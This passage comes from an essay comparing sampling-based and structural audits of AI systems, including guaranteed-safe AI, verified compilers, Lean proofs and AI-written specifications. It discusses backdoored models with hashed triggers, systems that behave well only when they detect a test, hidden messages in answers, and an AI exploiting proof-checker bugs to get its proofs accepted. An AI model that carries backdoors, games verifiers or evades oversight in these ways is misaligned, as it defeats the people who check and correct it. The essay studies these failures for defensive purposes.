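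It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. A secret password is easy to learn from examples but almost impossible to guess without them, so an auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate faces the same problem as the valve auditor with the 64-bit number. Kaneko notes that in practice such examples come from red-teaming or post-incident analysis.

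## How structural audits compare

If the valve AI is an ordinary program, an inspector who reads its code will see the line that checks for the 64-bit trigger and can object to that line without waiting 600 years for a random request to contain the trigger.

Explicit rules can also support a claim about every possible request. Suppose the plant model predicts that if the pressure is P bar and an operator opens a valve by v units, the pressure will stay at or below P + 2v + 1 for the next minute. The extra 1 allows for disturbances. The vessel is safe up to 10 bar, and the AI approves a request only if

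P + 2v + 1 ≤ 10.

Therefore, no approved request takes the pressure above 10 bar. The argument doesn't use an input distribution, so an attacker can't weaken it by choosing unusual requests.

The conclusion can still be wrong about the real plant because of corrosion, because the vessel bursts at 9 bar, or because the plant's computer isn't running the rule the inspector read.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

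Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe how to build AI systems that allow arguments of this kind. Their framework has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

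The guarantee can be a proof that the AI never breaks the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does. The AI can remain a black box. For example, a huge neural network could propose valve settings while a simple verifier checks each one against the plant model. The verifier would reject any setting that is dangerous according to the plant model, even if the network had an undetectable backdoor.

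Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part on a numbered scale. The table gives three options from each scale.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | A black-box simulator learned from data (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics (4) |
| Specification (0 to 7) | The intuitions of human judges (1) | Parts that AI writes and people audit (5) | A complete statement of everything people might want (7) |
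| Verifier (0 to 10) | Ad hoc testing (1) | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A sound bound on the failure probability, or a proof (9) |

They argue that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Automated red-teaming is at level 4. Most of the estimators in earlier sections seem to rank no higher than level 6, because they approach the right answer only as the number of runs grows and usually give no bound on the remaining error.

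### What is left for people to check

Writing world models and specifications by hand is slow, and may be impossible for very complicated environments, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of the work. People would not have to understand the AI or its proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a program of a few hundred lines can do it. They would still have to trust that program. They would also have to judge whether the world model matches the world and whether the specification captures what they want, since no proof can settle either question.

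Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* against leaving the modelling entirely to AI, which might make mistakes or deliberately mislead people. She would have narrow AI systems assist human experts instead, for example by pointing out surprising consequences of a draft. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also generate cases on which two draft specifications disagree. Suppose one draft for the valve AI limits only the peak pressure, and another also limits how long the pressure can stay high. An inspector shown a case where the pressure stays at 9.9 bar for a week can say which draft is right without reading either formula.

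### What testing has found in verified software

The best evidence on how much a proof is worth comes from tests of software that others had already proved correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers ran each program through several compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, and checked whether the translated programs gave different results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs.

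One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its core preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Csmith found six mistranslations that came from the front end, which nobody had verified. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the target processor, which left out a limit on the size of a certain number. But Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle section, and in about six years of processor time they found no mistranslations in the latest development version. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, because the same search found bugs in the middle section of every other compiler.

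Testing also improved the ordinary compilers. The share of a million random programs that the LLVM compiler mistranslated fell from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. However, it had jumped to 7.5% in version 2.4, so good results for one version were poor evidence about a later one. LLVM's developers were fixing the bugs that Csmith found, so the final figure is probably lower than it would be on other programs.

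*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server applied an old update again when the network duplicated a message |
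| Verification tools | 3 | A verifier could accept an incorrect program if a signal from the operating system interrupted it |
| Specifications and test cases | 2 | The specification allowed the system to carry out one request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

Fonseca and colleagues searched three systems with proofs for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs, which are common even in mature systems without proofs. They did find 16 other bugs. The faulty connecting parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, which made heavy testing practical, and a toolkit that tests only the unproved parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The three systems were research prototypes, and commercial products might have fewer bugs of this kind.

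AI systems can now write such proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. The agents proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A Claude agent, which was not told that the code came with proofs, attacked it with 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

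Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled code gave a different answer from its mathematical definition. The researchers used the two answers to derive a contradiction, from which they could "prove" anything. This worked only if the proof relied on the compiler, which users can check by having Lean list the proof's assumptions. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports a more serious flaw, since fixed, that led both Lean's core checker and an independent checker to accept a false proof.

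Someone writing a proof in good faith would be very unlikely to trigger a flaw in the checker by accident. The risk is greater if an AI has an incentive to get its proofs accepted, because its attempts then amount to an adversarial search for such flaws.

Rounding can also make a proof wrong about the program that runs. In the 32-bit number format common in neural networks, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A proof that uses exact arithmetic might show that a network's safety score always stays slightly above zero, while rounding pushes the computed score below it. The proof has to model the rounding or leave enough margin for it.

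### Errors in AI-written specifications

A specification can be wrong even when the proof and the checker are right. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. An AI-written specification required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a function that turned "a" into "Q" would have met it. The specification also ruled out valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted this specification, and also accepted one that required nothing.

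A specification that is too weak can go unnoticed until something goes wrong, while people tend to notice one that is too strict because it blocks things they want to do. *Re:Form* (2025) classified 115 failures by an AI model that wrote programs and specifications in the verification language Dafny. In 60 cases the specification was too weak, in 51 it could not be verified, and in 4 it required almost nothing. The verifier alone would have caught the 51, but many of the weak specifications passed verification, and only a comparison with a correct specification revealed the problem.

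AI systems may also copy a program's faults into its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on programs that did not meet their written requirements. Only about a quarter of these programs received a valid specification that matched the requirement. Most of the other specifications failed verification, but some let the faulty program pass. In one group of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications that followed the faulty code and 12 that were merely too weak. In another group, the figures were 21 and 13.

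For the valve AI, a specification of the first kind might read "approve a setting if it is safe or if the reference number has this value". The program would meet this specification. One precaution is to have the AI write the specification from the requirements without seeing the code, although this wouldn't prevent other mistakes.

World models have a similar problem. *SysMoBench* (2025) tested whether AI models could write formal descriptions of real computer systems, and they sometimes imitated textbook examples and left out important details of the actual system. A model of an industrial plant written this way might describe a typical plant very well but omit a corroded pipe in the real one. Still, the AI-written descriptions were good enough to reproduce known bugs in five systems.

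These studies mostly used smaller or older models than today's best, which may do better. But human review isn't a dependable safeguard either. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of math problems for testing AI provers.

AI reviewers can help if people check what they flag. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that they catch most errors in formal statements but raise many false alarms. They are least reliable when a statement looks reasonable but doesn't preserve the intended meaning. In *Fyan* (2026), a structured audit of 300 statements correctly judged 22 that a single overall reading got wrong. Six of these involved errors that are easy to overlook, such as the scope of a condition or the range of an interval.

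Another check is to run the specification on concrete cases where people already know the right verdict. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark in which this caught errors that AI judges had missed. This check amounts to a sampling audit of the specification, so it will miss any error that its cases don't trigger.

### Objections to structural audits

A correct specification may be impossible to write for some tasks. O'Kelly and colleagues argue in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that driving is one of them. Suppose a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, and nobody gets hurt. Whether this was correct depends on how much danger the car caused and which exceptions the specification allows. No car could meet a rule against all crashes, because another driver can always cause one. A rule against crashes that are the car's fault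 would require a precise definition of fault.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook that ranks rules by priority, so that avoiding a collision could come before stopping at a red light. Someone would still have to decide how much danger to others is acceptable. Sampling also needs a definition of failure, and O'Kelly and colleagues counted near-collisions regardless of blame. But an estimated failure rate can still be useful if a few cases are misjudged, while a single unavoidable crash would refute a claim about every case.

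Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects more broadly that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about whether a defective transistor would stop the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

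Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are much too complicated to model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology required is far beyond the state of the art.

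Dickson also says that the framework's supporters expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the framework doesn't depend on such a guarantee, because a specification can allow a stated probability of harm.

Ammann answers the complexity objection by arguing that a world model must be correct but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For a virus, she suggests checking only whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, and blocking the virus if so. This check doesn't require simulating a whole body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one of the ways DNA could do harm.

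A more cautious model makes the AI refuse more requests. If the valve inspector replaces the 1 in P + 2v + 1 with a 4, the proof tolerates much larger disturbances, but the AI must refuse every request for which P + 2v is above 6. If the model is cautious enough, the plant can't run at all. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* doubts that anyone can build models that are both cautious enough to be right and precise enough to be useful. Another commenter asks how one would build such a model of human psychology.

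Ammann would also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler, trusted controller when the two disagree. The verifier then only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the plant will remain in a state from which the backup controller can recover, so the main AI doesn't have to be safe indefinitely. The commenter who doubts cautious models objects that monitoring would be pointless with a real guarantee. I think this misreads the framework, because its guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still holds.

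Ammann, a leading defender of structural audits, doesn't think the framework is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She considers it a better fit for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists already understand well. She therefore doesn't offer structural audits as a replacement for sampling in the language models discussed in earlier sections.

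### Using sampling to check the world model

When a structural audit is possible, sampling can test the world model it relies on. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) start with a set of starting conditions that a simplified model classifies as safe, then use a more detailed simulator to look for failures inside that set.

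In one example, a car must brake without hitting the car in front. The simplified model assumes that it can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, but in the detailed simulation it manages only 3. At 30 metres per second, a car needs 56 metres to stop at the first rate and 150 metres at the second, so some of the "safe" starting conditions lead to a crash. The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict which starting conditions lead to a crash. Run the simulator mostly where the classifier is least certain, and sometimes at random.
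2. Draw a boundary around the predicted crashes.
3. Take a share α of the test cases from inside the boundary and the rest from the original distribution over the whole set.
4. Reweight the results and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability.

The bound is

m + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of test cases, m is the average of the weighted failures, V is their variance, and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. W is the largest possible weight, 1/(1 − α).

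This bound remains valid even if the search misses a whole region of crashes, because cases from the original distribution keep every weight below W. An ordinary importance sampling error bar is not guaranteed to be valid in that situation. However, the bound is looser than the one from naive sampling. With α = 0.5, 95% confidence and no failures, it is about 17/N, compared with 3/N for naive sampling, so certifying a rate below one in a million would take about 17 million clean runs.

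The method does better when there are failures to measure. In the braking example, the gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for naive sampling. Dietrich and colleagues still treat the detailed simulator as the truth, so an error in the simulator would carry over to the bound.

An auditor could search for mistakes in the valve AI's plant model in a similar way, using the difference between predicted and measured pressure as the score. The score usually changes gradually, so splitting and the cross-entropy method can use it to guide the search toward larger errors. If the search shows that the pressure can exceed the prediction by 0.5 bar when two valves open together, engineers can raise the margin from 1 to 1.5 bar, and the proof works as before.

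The auditor also needs to know how often the model is still wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a 90% chance of getting through a million approvals safely, ε can be at most about one in 10 million. To establish that bound by the rule of three, the auditor would need about 28 million comparisons between the model and the plant with no errors.

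The structural audit has therefore moved much of the sampling problem from the AI to the plant model. This is often an improvement, because a plant doesn't behave differently when it is being tested, its sensors may already have recorded years of data, and engineers can keep the same plant model when they replace the AI. But the AI's choices affect which conditions occur. An AI trained to maximise output may learn to favour settings that the plant model wrongly passes, and the old records might contain hardly any data on those settings.

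### Which failures each kind of audit can find

A structural audit only partly succeeds against a hashed trigger. Suppose the valve program hashes each request and approves any setting if the result equals a stored value. An inspector can see this branch in the code, but can't find a request that makes it run without reversing the hash. A verifier couldn't produce such a request either, or prove that none exists. The inspector can still refuse to certify the program until somebody removes the branch. If the trigger is in a neural network's weights, there may be no readable branch to find.

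If a verifier checks every output in real use, a system that recognises tests gains nothing by behaving well only in them. It could still look for harmful outputs that the specification allows, such as a correct answer with a hidden message in its wording. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the system can only give that answer or decline to answer. However, few tasks outside mathematics and engineering have a single correct answer.

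The table assumes that the structural audit has explicit rules to examine, or a verifier that checks every output.

| Failure | Naive sampling | Strengthened sampling | Structural audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual tail | Misses it if it is rarer than about one in the number of runs | Works well, because a score leads towards the failures | Works if the world model covers the extreme conditions |
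| Several separate regions | Finds each region eventually, because it samples all of them at their natural rates | Can miss a region and still report a small error | Covers all regions, because a proof doesn't have to find them one by one |
| Exact trigger | Almost never hits it | Fails, because no score leads to it | Finds it, because the code contains the trigger value |
| Hashed trigger | Almost never hits it | Fails, because near misses look like any other input | Shows that the branch exists, but not which input opens it |
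| Wrong world model | Unaffected on the real system, but wrong in a simulator with the same error | Can search for the model's mistakes if there is better data to compare it with | Fails, because the proof is only about the model |
| Wrong specification | Fails if the failure detector has the same gap, though people may notice bad outcomes | Fails for the same reason, and may concentrate on the detector's false alarms | Proves the wrong claim, though people can read the specification and object |
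| Test-aware system | Measures only how the system behaves in tests | Has the same problem, unless it can detect the system's rare mistakes about whether it is in a test | Works within the limits of the specification, because the guarantee also applies in real use |
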